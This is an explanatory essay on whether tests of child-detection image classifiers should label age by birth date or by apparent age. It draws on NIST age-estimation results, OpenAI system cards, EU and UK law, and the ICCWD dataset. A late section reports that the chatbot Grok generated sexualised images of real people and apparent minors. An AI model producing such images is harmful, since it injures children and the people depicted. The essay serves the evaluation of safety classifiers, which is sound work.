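# Apparent age or chronological age: what counts as ground truth when testing classifiers that detect children

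## What an "under 18" label can record

A child-detection classifier predicts whether an image shows a person under 18. Testers measure its accuracy by comparing its output with labels they treat as correct, called the *ground truth*. Ground truth is harder to establish for age than for most objects because a photograph does not show a date of birth. An "under 18" label may come from a birth record, the average guess of several dozen strangers or the opinion of one person hired to sort pictures, and these sources can give different labels for people near 18.

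### Uses of child detection

Online platforms have special rules for images of minors. YouTube and TikTok restrict footage of minors drinking or smoking, and TikTok and Instagram limit the money that users can earn from content showing minors (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, 2025). Companies that run image and video generators have similar rules for uploads. OpenAI's video generator Sora refused to animate any picture that contained a person under 18 (*Sora System Card*, 2024). In Sora 2, an upload that may show a minor triggers tighter limits on whatever the user generates from it (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025).

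Police use classifiers that detect children to help decide which files on a seized device a human should look at first, because a device can hold far more files than an investigator has time to open.

Developers of image generators also use classifiers to filter training data before they train a model. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training datasets. The child-protection organisation Thorn explains that removing only illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. The filters still let some images through. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested more than 20 detection methods in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), and the best found 94% of the children.

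In an age check, the person in the image is the user, and the usual method estimates age from the face. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes this as finding out whether the user "*looks* like a minor or an adult". Eighteen is the most common cut-off. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of research on age checks, found a cut-off at 18 in 38% of publications, at 13 in 24%, at 21 in 8% and at 16 in 7%. The review connects 16 with new restrictions on social media. In Australia, for example, certain social media platforms have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts since 10 December 2025, according to the regulator eSafety.

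### Scoring a classifier

A classifier can fail in two ways: it can miss an image of a child, or it can flag an image that has no child in it. Testers therefore report two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of images of children that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of images without a child that it flags. OpenAI's counts for the Sora classifier, from December 2024, show the arithmetic. For realistic images they were:

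| Label on the image | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1,555 | 34 | 1,589 |
| Adult | 36 | 1,334 | 1,370 |

The true positive rate is 1,555 divided by 1,589, or 97.9%. The false positive rate is 36 divided by 1,370, or 2.6%. (The system card lists an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults, but the counts give 97.37%. The next row lists 97.37%, so the two figures were probably swapped.) OpenAI does not explain how the images were labeled, so a reader cannot tell whether the 1,589 "children" were people known to be under 18 or people who looked under 18. Its more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions several sets of evaluations for risks around minors but gives no separate figures for child detection.

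Some developers report *precision*, the share of flagged images that belong in the category, instead of the false positive rate. Precision depends on the mix of images in the test as well as on the classifier. The fewer children the test contains, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives a later classifier's recall (another name for the true positive rate) as 97% and its precision as 80%, so about one in five flagged images did not belong in the category.

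All of these figures depend on the *target*, the category the classifier is meant to detect. OpenAI's target for Sora was realistic images of children, since its policy allowed non-sexual cartoons and drawings of them. The classifier also flagged 323 of the 1,050 pictures of fictitious children in the test set, and OpenAI counted these flags as errors. Kireev and colleagues count a drawing or a statue of a child as a child. With the same classifier and images, their wider target makes the 323 flags correct and the other 727 pictures misses, which lowers the true positive rate from 97.9% to 71.2%.

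Even if everyone agrees that a classifier should detect real people under 18, someone still has to decide which test images show such a person.

### Three ages and the labels they give

*Chronological age* is the time from a person's birth to when the image was made. Calculating it requires both dates, because a school photograph of someone who is now 40 still shows a child. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) scores its program on this kind of age. Its error measure at 18 is the share of people truly under 18 whom the program places at or above 18 plus a safety margin. With the margin at zero, this is one minus the true positive rate.

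*Apparent age* is the average age that a stated group of observers would guess from the image. The group must be stated because different observers may produce a different average. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) describes apparent age as subjective and often biased, so a model that predicts it has to approximate human perception.

An *annotator guess* is one labeller's judgement of age, which may lie some way from that average.

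Each of the three turns into a yes/no label in the same way. Write *c* for the chronological age, *a* for the apparent age and *g* for the annotator guess:

- the chronological label is "child" if *c* < 18;
- the apparent-age label is "child" if *a* < 18;
- the annotator's label is "child" if *g* < 18.

Converting an age to an "under 18" label records only whether the age is below 18. A person one week short of an 18th birthday gets the same label as a toddler and a different label from someone two weeks older. A difference of a few years between *c*, *a* and *g* therefore doesn't affect the label for most images, but it can change the label for *borderline images*, those of people who are, or look, roughly 15 to 21.

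Two separate errors part the three ages. Clapés, Bilici and colleagues, in *From apparent to real age*, call them target bias and guess bias. *Target bias* is the gap between the average guess and the real age, *a* − *c*. (The "target" in this phrase is the person in the photograph, and has nothing to do with the target of a classifier.) *Guess bias* is the gap between one person's guess and the average, *g* − *a*. Together they make up the whole error of a single annotator:

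*g* − *c* = (*a* − *c*) + (*g* − *a*)

The split is useful because a tester can reduce guess bias, but not target bias, by averaging guesses from more people. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in the average. But if a person looks older than they are, additional observers will be misled in much the same way as the first, and the average will settle on an age that is too high.

In practice, the two are harder to separate than in the algebra. Clapés and colleagues found that observers' average error varied with the ethnicity of the person in the picture. But they had no record of the observers' own ethnicity, and they point out that the two biases are hard to tell apart when the group of observers is unbalanced. An apparent difference between faces may therefore reflect who was asked to guess.

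### One 17-year-old, three labels

Take an invented person, aged 17. Observers on average take this person for 21. One annotator, working alone, guesses 16. The target bias is +4 years and the guess bias is −5, so the annotator ends up only one year from the truth. The labels come out as follows:

| Source of the label | Age | Label | If the classifier flags the image | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
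| Chronological age | 17 | Child | Correct | Miss |
| Apparent age | 21 | Not a child | False alarm | Correct |
| Annotator guess | 16 | Child | Correct | Miss |

Suppose a classifier does not flag an image of a person who is under 18 but looks like an adult. This counts as a missed child if the label records chronological age, which lowers the true positive rate, but as a correctly unflagged adult if the label records apparent age, which lowers the false positive rate. The choice of label therefore determines which rate the image affects, as well as whether the output is scored as correct.

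The annotator's answer matches the birth date only because two errors cancelled out. *Label noise* occurs when labels differ from the target they are supposed to record. This label contains no noise if the target is people who are under 18, but it is wrong if the target is people who look under 18 to the average observer.

The gap can exceed four years. A figure from Luc Van Gool's laboratory at ETH Zurich shows a 20-year-old whose age three observers guessed as 28, 32 and 27. Their average is 29, so the target bias is nine years, while the age-estimation program DEX put the same face at 23.4. All of these ages are above 18, so a yes/no label would not record the disagreement. The label would show it only for someone a few years younger.

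The opposite case is an adult who looks like a minor. OpenAI warns that its GPT-4o classifier may incorrectly flag "younger-looking adults" as children, and says it tuned the classifier to answer "child" when an image is borderline or ambiguous. Calling these flags incorrect assumes that the label records chronological age, because under an apparent-age label it would be correct to flag an adult whom most people take for 16.

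An average can also hide how many observers thought they were looking at a child. If five people guess the 17-year-old's age as 16, 17, 17, 24 and 31, the average is 21 and the apparent-age label is "not a child", although three of the five guesses were under 18. Guesses of 16, 20, 22, 23 and 24 also average 21 and give the same label, but only one of them is under 18.

### Where labels come from

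Official records give the most exact chronological ages. NIST, the US standards agency, tests age-estimation programs on about 11.5 million government photographs. The ages are exact to the day for visa, application and border photographs and to the year for mugshots. Researchers without access to such records reconstruct the dates. IMDB-WIKI, a collection of more than 500,000 pictures from two websites, relies on an estimate of when each photograph was taken. Its labels record chronological age, but with errors, because the information attached to the pictures is sometimes wrong, as Jamo (2025) notes in *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace*.

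Asking people how old somebody looks is easier, which Jamo gives as one reason apparent age is common in practice. The thorough way is to collect many guesses for each face. For APPA-REAL, a set of faces with both real and apparent ages, about 38 people guessed the age in each picture. Clapés and colleagues say this brings the standard error of the average down to 0.3 years. That figure measures how steady the average is, not how close it comes to the real age.

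Far more often, only a few annotators label the images. Two of the researchers who built ICCWD, the dataset from Kireev and colleagues, labelled every image in it, with instructions to go by apparent age and to choose "Child" when they thought it more likely than not. Although such instructions specify apparent age, two people can only supply their own guesses at it, and the biases in so few guesses have little chance to cancel out.

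Labels can also come from another program. UTKFace is a widely used collection of more than 20,000 faces. AICIP, the group that released it, estimated the ages with DEX, the program in the ETH Zurich figure, and had a human annotator check them. Such a label is neither a birth date nor an average of human guesses. A new classifier's score on UTKFace therefore partly measures its agreement with DEX. If the classifier repeats a DEX error that the annotator didn't correct, the test counts its answer as correct.

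Some collections cannot supply an "under 18" label. Kireev and colleagues mention face datasets that sort ages into bands such as 10–19 or 15–20, which don't show whether a person is under 18.

A user's declared age differs from all of these because it is an unchecked claim about chronological age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes it as one of several signals used to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor.

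An "under 18" label could record any of three things as ground truth. The argument for chronological age is that whether a person is under 18 doesn't depend on how old they look. The argument for apparent age is that a classifier has only the image to go on, and that many jurisdictions include apparent age in their legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The argument for keeping all the observers' judgements of each image is that a single yes or no hides how much they disagreed.

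## The case for chronological age

The law protects children according to their date of birth, so a 16-year-old who looks 22 is still a child, with the same rights as one who looks 12. A classifier that does not flag a picture of the older-looking 16-year-old has missed a child, and a test that counts the result as correct is using the wrong label. Chronological age is also a more consistent label, because apparent age can change with the observer.

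### Laws that turn on actual age

Section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, defines a minor as "any person under the age of eighteen years". This definition applies to federal offences of sexual exploitation of children and does not mention how old the person looks. Under the same section, an "identifiable minor" can be someone "who was a minor at the time the visual depiction was created", and chronological age also refers to the person's age at that time.

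In 1984 Congress raised the cut-off in this definition from 16 to 18. A tester who has exact ages can apply either cut-off to the same images, while one who has only yes/no labels made for 18 would have to relabel the images to test at 16.

In section 2257, Congress also requires producers of sexually explicit material to find out each performer's date of birth "by examination of an identification document" and keep a record of it. A producer's honest belief that a performer looked 25 does not meet that duty.

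Access to such material can also depend on the viewer's actual age. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults.

Meta now has similar obligations. In August 2026 a federal judge entered a consent judgment between the company and state attorneys general (PPC Land, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the settlement sets goals for how often Meta's age checks may identify a minor as over 18 and provides for regular outside audits. An auditor can calculate that rate only for users whose real ages are known from another source.

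### Why the Supreme Court rejected "appears to be"

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended a federal ban on sexually explicit images of real children to any such image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". This wording covered computer-generated images and images of adults who looked young. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

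Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, is based on the reason for having such a ban. In an earlier case, *New York v. Ferber*, the Court had let a state ban material made with real children, because making it abuses a child and circulating it injures the child again. Neither harm occurs if everyone in a film is an adult, so the "appears to be" wording covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". *Ferber* had even suggested that a director who needed a young character could cast an adult who looked younger, but the 1996 Act made that a crime.

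The government replied that experts may be unable to tell a photograph of a real child from a generated image, so prosecutors needed a ban on both. Kennedy answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The Act let some defendants escape conviction by proving that every performer was an adult, but Kennedy found this inadequate, partly because a person who did not make a film may be unable to find out who the actors were. Justice O'Connor would have kept the ban on realistic computer-generated images, but agreed with the majority that the ban on images of adults who look young was too broad.

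The ruling supports counting it as a false alarm when a classifier flags an adult who looks 16. But it restricts only what the state may punish, so a company can still send a picture of a young-looking adult to a human reviewer. Congress also kept appearance in the statute when, in 2003, it replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" for digital and computer images.

### NIST's tests

NIST's tests of age-estimation programs use chronological age as ground truth on a very large scale. Developers submit a program, and NIST runs it on government photographs and compares each estimate with the age in the accompanying record. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, reported results for six commercial prototypes on four collections:

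| Photographs | Images | People | Ages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants at US consular offices in Mexico | 6,249,294 | 5,738,091 | 0–99 |
| Applicants at US immigration offices | 1,054,704 | 802,332 | 14–98 |
| Travellers entering the United States | 2,715,230 | 632,520 | 14–91 |
| People under arrest in the United States | 1,482,667 | 1,482,667 | 18–99 |

Children under 14 appear only in the visa photographs, which all come from one country. The mugshots contain nobody under 18. Most of the programme's evidence on teenagers from other countries therefore starts at age 14 and comes from the immigration and border photographs. The immigration applicants were born in more than 100 countries, and the analysis uses 34 of those countries, grouped into six regions.

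NIST's main measure near the age limit is modelled on a shop that asks for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than a *challenge age*, *T*. The program passes everyone whose estimated age is *T* or more, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way, such as with an identity document. For a legal limit of 18, a common choice is *T* = 25, hence the name *Challenge 25*. The seven-year gap is a safety margin against overestimates.

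NIST calls it a false positive when someone under 18 passes, because its test looks for people who are old enough. A child-detection classifier looks for children, so for such a classifier the same event is a miss. With *c* for chronological age and *e* for the program's estimate, the miss rate is

miss rate = (people with *c* < 18 and *e* ≥ *T*) ÷ (people with *c* < 18)

This equals one minus the true positive rate. The false alarms are the adults whom the program does not pass, those with *c* ≥ 18 and *e* < *T*. (NIST calls them false negatives.)

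The next table gives the miss rates for the immigration photographs in May 2024, each averaged over two sexes and six regions of birth.

| Program | Age 14, *T* = 25 | Age 15, *T* = 25 | Age 16, *T* = 25 | Age 17, *T* = 25 | Age 17, *T* = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| ROC | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Yoti | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
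| Dermalog | 3.9% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| Unissey | 4.7% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| Neurotechnology | 20.0% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 12.3% |

All six programs missed more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds, and for ROC the difference was fivefold. A single miss rate for "children" therefore depends heavily on how many 17-year-olds are in the test. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a tester who ignores the mix of ages will get unrepresentative results. To correct for the mix, the tester needs to know each person's age, which an "under 18" label doesn't give.

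Testing against birth dates also shows how error rates differ between groups. Among 17-year-old males, Neurotechnology's program missed 6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Clapés and colleagues found that human observers' average error also varies with the ethnicity of the person in the picture. If observers and a program overestimate the age of the same group, a test that uses the observers' labels will count many of the program's misses as correct. This is perhaps the best practical argument for chronological age, because it doesn't depend on any particular law.

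### Results from 2014 to 2026

The best program in NIST's 2014 test placed 67% of people within five years of their actual age, with an average error of 4.3 years. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran newer programs on the same visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, though the best program of 2024 beat the best of 2014 on only 61% of the photographs. In an August 2025 update, Hanaoka and colleagues list a Cognitec program with an average error of 2.6 years on visa photographs of people aged 18 to 24. The lowest average error for that group in May 2024 was 3.2 years.

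Average error is a poor guide to how a classifier performs at 18, because it doesn't show how many errors are large overestimates. Challenge 25 measures those directly. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update on NIST's latest figures, dated 15 May 2026, reports that a new program from Dermalog had the lowest miss rate, 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. The lowest rate had been 4.7% in May 2024 and 2.4% in October 2024, when Biometric Update reported that Idemia's program had come first.

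The error ranges of the 2.4% and the 1.7% overlap, although the drop since May 2024 looks large. The 4.7% covers only 17-year-olds in immigration photographs, and the 2026 article does not state which ages its figure covers. There is no Challenge 25 result from 2014 to compare with these, because NIST at that time had programs estimate only an age and summarised the errors in years.

A low rate on one kind of photograph may not carry over to another. Immigration photographs show a single face, looking at the camera, against a plain background. Border officers use webcams, often in poor light and with the traveller's head turned. According to Biometric Update, the lowest Challenge 25 miss rate on the border photographs in May 2024 was 13.0%. That is nearly three times the lowest rate on the immigration photographs. Most pictures on the web or on a seized device are less controlled than either.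 NIST (2026) still scores new programs on the same four collections, so the latest figures have the same limitation. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, notes that NIST's rankings also shift with the weighting of ages, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold.

### Errors in recorded ages

If a record is wrong, an age label taken from it will be wrong too. Hanaoka and colleagues state how precise the birth dates in each collection are, but their description of the collections doesn't estimate how many dates are wrong. They do reject the race labels in the mugshot records as unreliable.

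Hanaoka and colleagues consider whether a wrong birth date could explain the results for Noah Kalina, an artist who has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000. NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. All six programs overestimated Kalina's age in nearly every one, with average errors between 3.8 and 9.7 years. Hanaoka and colleagues note that a wrong birth date would produce a steady error of this kind, but Kalina's date of birth is public. They conclude that either something about Kalina's appearance leads the programs to overestimate, or the programs respond to something outside the face. Nobody can check birth dates against public information in this way for several million anonymous visa applicants.

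Even correct birth records can be too imprecise to show whether someone was under 18. The mugshot records contain only the year of birth, so someone born in 1992 and arrested in 2010 could have been 17 or 18, depending on whether the birthday came before the arrest. If birthdays and arrests fall evenly across the year, about half of the people arrested in the year they turn 18 are still 17 at the time.

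Ages gathered from the web are much less reliable. A public figure's date of birth is easy to find, but the date of a photograph often is not, so whoever builds the dataset has to infer it from a caption or the date of posting. IMDB-WIKI depends on these estimates. Each year of error in the photograph's date adds a year of error to the age. For example, a person born in March 1995 is 17 in a photograph taken in June 2012. If somebody posts it in June 2014 and the dataset uses that date, the recorded age is 19 and the label changes from "child" to "not a child".

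Calculating age from the date a photograph was posted can only make the recorded age too high, because people post photographs after taking them. Near the cut-off, this error labels some children as adults. A picture can also show someone other than the person whose page it came from, and the recorded age could then be wrong by decades. Such labels are noisy even for a tester who has chosen chronological age as the target.

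### Images without a birth date

Most pictures on the web have no record of the subject's age, and the file gives no way to find out who the person is or when the picture was taken. Kennedy's point about film actors applies here too, since someone who only holds a copy may be unable to establish who is in it. A tester who insists on birth dates can therefore use only photographs that come with them, such as passport-style portraits and pictures of celebrities. These may differ from the images on which a platform or a police force will use the classifier.

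A tester also cannot work out the missing age from the picture, because appearance does not determine age. One of NIST's researchers, aged 58, recorded a 60-second video of himself talking, smiling, frowning and taking off his glasses. The programs' estimates of his age varied by several years between frames. His actual age did not change during that minute, so the variation must have come from what the camera recorded or how the programs processed it. Similarly, two people with equally youthful faces may be 16 and 20, and a classifier given only their faces will treat them alike.

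A person produced by an image generator has no birth date, so chronological age cannot supply a label for the image. The tester has to leave the image out or label it by how old the person appears.

A defender of chronological age can concede most of this by separating the target from the label. The person in a picture has an age even if the tester has no birth date to use as a label. Section 2256 draws a similar distinction, since it does not require proof of who an "identifiable minor" is. A tester can therefore treat annotators' guesses as estimates of actual age and measure how accurate such guesses are on faces whose ages are on record. This works only for real people. It also weakens the claim that chronological labels do not depend on the observer, since the label for most images would be somebody's guess.

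### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Defenders of chronological age argue that a classifier makes an error whenever it misses a child, even if the error was unavoidable. Suppose that everyone who sees a picture of a certain 17-year-old takes the person for 25. Marking a classifier down for not flagging the image may seem unfair, because nothing in the picture reveals the person's age, but on this view the classifier still failed to detect a child.

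How useful it is to test a classifier on children who look like adults depends on what the score is for. If a developer wants to know which of two classifiers makes better use of an image, cases that neither could get right are of little help. But a company or a regulator usually wants to know how many children a system will miss, and leaving out the hardest cases would make the system look safer than it is. The difficulty of these cases is a good reason to report them separately, but not to relabel them as adults.

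Safety margins absorb part of the error. Under Challenge 25, a 17-year-old whom the program takes for 22 is still asked for proof of age. Hanaoka and colleagues estimate what a margin gains and costs by combining the miss rates at different ages:

weighted miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is the miss rate at age *i*, *w*ᵢ is the share of the population that age, and *p*ᵢ is the likelihood that someone that age would try to use the age-restricted service. They assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and they describe the model as ad hoc. With these weights, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut ROC's miss rate from 13.1% to 0.1%. It also raised the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who would need a second check from 4.9% to 22.1%.

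Young adults are flagged much more often than those averages suggest. At a challenge age of 25, the six programs of May 2024 would have sent between 62% and 94% of 18-year-olds for another check. That may be tolerable at a website, where an adult can then show an identity document. A developer who filters training data can also accept many false alarms, since they remove only some pictures of adults. In a police search, however, an investigator has to open each extra file that is flagged, and often has only the picture to judge whether the person is 17 or 19.

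## The case for apparent age

A classifier often has only the picture to judge from, as does the investigator who opens a flagged file. Supporters of apparent age conclude that a test should measure how well a classifier judges the picture. They add that some laws depend on how old a person looks, and that people in drawings and generated images have only an apparent age. Kireev and colleagues labelled ICCWD, their dataset of captioned web images, by apparent age.

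### Errors that an apparent-age label removes

Two people with equally youthful faces may be 16 and 20, as defenders of chronological age admit. Let *q* be the share of people with a certain appearance who are under 18. A classifier that goes by appearance gives all of them the same answer. If it flags them, it is wrong about the adults, a share of 1 − *q*. If it doesn't, it is wrong about the children, a share of *q*. Its lowest possible error rate for these people is therefore

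min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

Suppose 100 people look alike and 40 of them are under 18. A classifier tested against chronological age will either miss the 40 children or raise 60 false alarms. If the labels are apparent ages instead, all 100 people get the same label, because the same observers would give them the same average age, and a classifier can classify all of them correctly.

Apparent-age labels make errors easier for a developer to interpret. An error means that the classifier judged the picture differently from the observers. Under chronological labels, an error may only mean that the person looks unusually old or young for their age, which further training can't fix.

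A classifier can sometimes get more out of a picture than people can, although the argument assumes it cannot. When it does, apparent-age labels penalise it for estimating real ages better than the observers do. In the ETH Zurich example, the program DEX came within 3.4 years of the person's real age, much closer than the three observers, but a test against apparent age would record an error of 5.6 years.

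### Laws that turn on appearance

The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011), which sets minimum rules for member states' criminal law on child sexual abuse, defines a child as anyone below 18. Its definition of illegal sexual material covers such children as well as "any person appearing to be a child" and "realistic images of a child". Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether to punish cases in which the person who appeared to be a child "was in fact 18 years of age or older".

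The next table applies the age part of that definition to three invented people.

| Person shown | Chronological label | Apparent-age label | Directive | Directive, in a state that exempts actual adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, looks 21 | Child | Not a child | Child | Child |
| Aged 20, looks 16 | Not a child | Child | Child | Not a child |
| Realistic generated person, looks 16 | None | Child | Child | Child |

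The directive supports apparent age less fully than its wording suggests. It counts someone as a child based on either actual or apparent age, so a tester following it would label an image "child" if *c* < 18 or *a* < 18. In a state that exempts actual adults, real people of known age get the same label as they would by chronological age alone. Appearance still matters there for generated people, and in practice probably also for real people whose age nobody can establish.

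British law relies on appearance for a narrower set of images. For ordinary photographs, the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, as amended up to April 2024, defines a child as a person under 18. A *pseudo-photograph*, which is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, is treated as showing a child if "the predominant impression conveyed is that the person shown is a child", even if some of the person's physical characteristics are those of an adult. This test resembles a labelling rule, since whoever applies it has to weigh mixed evidence and reach one overall judgement. Since 2008 it has also covered tracings and other images derived from photographs.

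The European Union is replacing its 2011 directive. The Council of the European Union's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the member states' negotiating position, keeps the phrase "appearing to be a child" and the optional exception for actual adults. It also adds "reproductions or representations" to the realistic images, to address AI-generated material. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a deal on the new rules in June 2026. *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*, the response from the child-protection network ECPAT, says the agreed definition clearly covers AI-generated content, even when made for personal use. A parliamentary committee approved the deal on 4 November, but *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, a page on the automated legislative tracker BILL, still lists formal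 adoption as pending. Until adoption, the 2011 wording applies, and the final text may differ from the Council's draft.

### Drawn and generated people

An author may give a cartoon character an official age, but that doesn't change how old the character looks. Image generators can also make a real person look older or younger than they are. If a film studio uses one to show a 40-year-old actor as a boy of 10, the chronological label for the picture is "not a child", although viewers see a child. A platform with rules about depictions of minors would presumably want its classifier to flag the picture.

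Illegal AI-generated material is now common enough for the choice of label to matter. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that assesses reported material, identified 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The most frequent age band in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* is 7 to 10. Few observers would disagree that someone who looks that young is under 18, so for much of this material it hardly matters whose perception of age a tester uses.

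How age is determined matters more in counts that include people who look close to 18. Two such counts from January 2026 concern the chatbot Grok, which was generating images for users of the social network X. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics got the ages by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model for the "apparent age" of anyone depicted. The 2% includes people who looked exactly 18 to the model, and the model's estimates may contain errors, like the DEX labels in UTKFace.

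The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) identified 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January, as The New York Times (2026) reported. Grok made roughly 4.6 million images in that period, so CCDH estimated a total of 23,338 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

News reports differ on how CCDH judged age. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces a table that describes the people as "likely" children and the analysis as AI-assisted. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson says that the images "appear to depict children" and that the sample was "manually reviewed". Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*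 gives the criterion as "clearly under the age of 18". Both a program and a person could have checked the sample, but the criteria are not equivalent, because someone who looks about 17 is perhaps "likely" to be a child but not "clearly" one. If CCDH applied the stricter criterion, its count leaves out many borderline images.

The New York Times found that some of the people in Grok's images were real, including actresses and others who appeared to be ordinary users of X. These people have birth dates, so it isn't necessary to count them by apparent age.

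### How Kireev and colleagues labelled ICCWD

In September 2024, Kireev and colleagues downloaded the 2,267,817 images still available from Conceptual Captions, Google's collection of 3.3 million captioned images from the web. Only 5.3% of the captions contained a word such as "child", "baby" or "girl", so a random sample seemed likely to include few children. They therefore ran an object detector, YOLO-11, which can recognise drawn figures and partly visible bodies, kept the 951,217 images in which it found a person, and drew 10,000 of these at random.

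Two of the authors labelled every image "Child" or "NoChild" according to five rules:

1. A child is a person under 18.
2. The label is "Child" if the annotator thinks it more likely than not that at least one person in the image is a child. The annotator has to choose one of the two labels.
3. The annotator goes by apparent age, using only the image, and must not look the person up.
4. Drawings, sculptures and cartoon characters of people count.
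5. Partly visible people and poor-quality images count if the annotator can identify a child.

Kireev and colleagues did not use the captions for labelling because they could not be sure that the captions were accurate. Google had already removed dates from them and replaced names with general words such as "actor".

The third rule lets annotators treat real and fictional people the same way. Kireev and colleagues explain the rule by saying that annotators should not try to find "the ground truth", meaning the person's real age. This wording suggests that they don't think apparent age settles whether somebody is a child, even though they score classifiers against it.

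The second rule differs slightly from apparent age as an average guess, because it uses the probability that anyone in the image is a child. Suppose an annotator sees two people and gives each a 30% chance of being under 18. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one is a child is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The label is then "Child", although the annotator thinks each person is probably an adult. Crowded pictures are more likely to get a "Child" label for this reason alone.

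The annotators labelled the first 1,000 images separately and then compared their answers. They corrected slips, such as overlooking a child in the background, and discussed differences of opinion about someone's age. If they still disagreed, they marked the image "Disagreement". They handled the other 9,000 images in the same way and ended up with 1,675 "Child" images, 8,262 "NoChild" images and 63 disagreements. They left the 63 out of their tests, which probably made the tests a little easier.

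### How the detectors scored

Kireev and colleagues tested a detector that used only captions, one that used only images, and a combination that flags an image if either detector does. The caption detector used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The image detector used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that finds faces and gives an age range for each. They turned the ranges into a yes/no answer in two ways. The *min-range rule* flags an image if the lower end of any face's range is below 18, and the *mid-range rule* flags it if the midpoint of any range is. If an image's only face has a range of 16 to 24, the min-range rule flags the image but the mid-range rule does not.

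| Detector | Input | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon, min-range rule | Image | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Amazon, mid-range rule | Image | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon, min-range rule | Both | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon, mid-range rule | Both | 72.5% | 5.6% |

(Kireev and colleagues print "Min-range" in both of the last two rows, but the lower rates fit the mid-range rule.)

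Even the method with the highest true positive rate missed about 410 of the 1,675 images of children. It also flagged about 680 images without a child, so roughly a third of its flags were false alarms.

Many of the misses had little to do with the choice between apparent and chronological age. Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the images of children, so changing the age threshold could not have caught them. Under the min-range rule, it missed another 20.4% in which it found a face but estimated no age low enough. In some of these, the face it found may have belonged to an adult next to the child.

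Images without a detectable face are a practical reason to use apparent age. NIST's portraits cannot test how a classifier handles a child facing away from the camera, but annotators can label apparent age in almost any picture, including the kinds a platform has to check.

Captions helped a good deal. DeepSeek-V3 detected 11.2% of the images of children that Amazon's service had missed under the min-range rule, measured as a share of all such images. Amazon's service would have needed a false positive rate 5.5 times as high, or about 28%, to reach a true positive rate of 74.9% by changing its threshold. But captions also misled DeepSeek-V3, which flagged one picture whose caption mentioned a "baby bump" and another whose caption described a loft "with twins". It also missed children when the caption did not suggest one, as with a caption about athletes at a national trial.

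The success of the combined method counts somewhat against the argument that a classifier has only the image. Platforms often also have captions, messages and account details, some of which may help indicate a person's real age. The argument is strongest for a classifier that receives only the image.

The rates also do not measure how accurate the detectors would have been if tested against birth dates. Kireev and colleagues attribute many of Amazon's false alarms to inaccurate age estimates, but they can compare those estimates only with the annotators' opinions. Some of the people Amazon's service placed under 18 may really have been under 18.

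### Whose perception counts

Apparent age depends on who is looking, but the directive does not specify who must find that a person appears to be a child, and the British Act does not specify who must form the "predominant impression". Two researchers judged apparent age for ICCWD, and a Google model did so for the AI Forensics count. Clapés and colleagues found that observers' errors vary with the ethnicity of the person in the picture, so the choice of observer matters.

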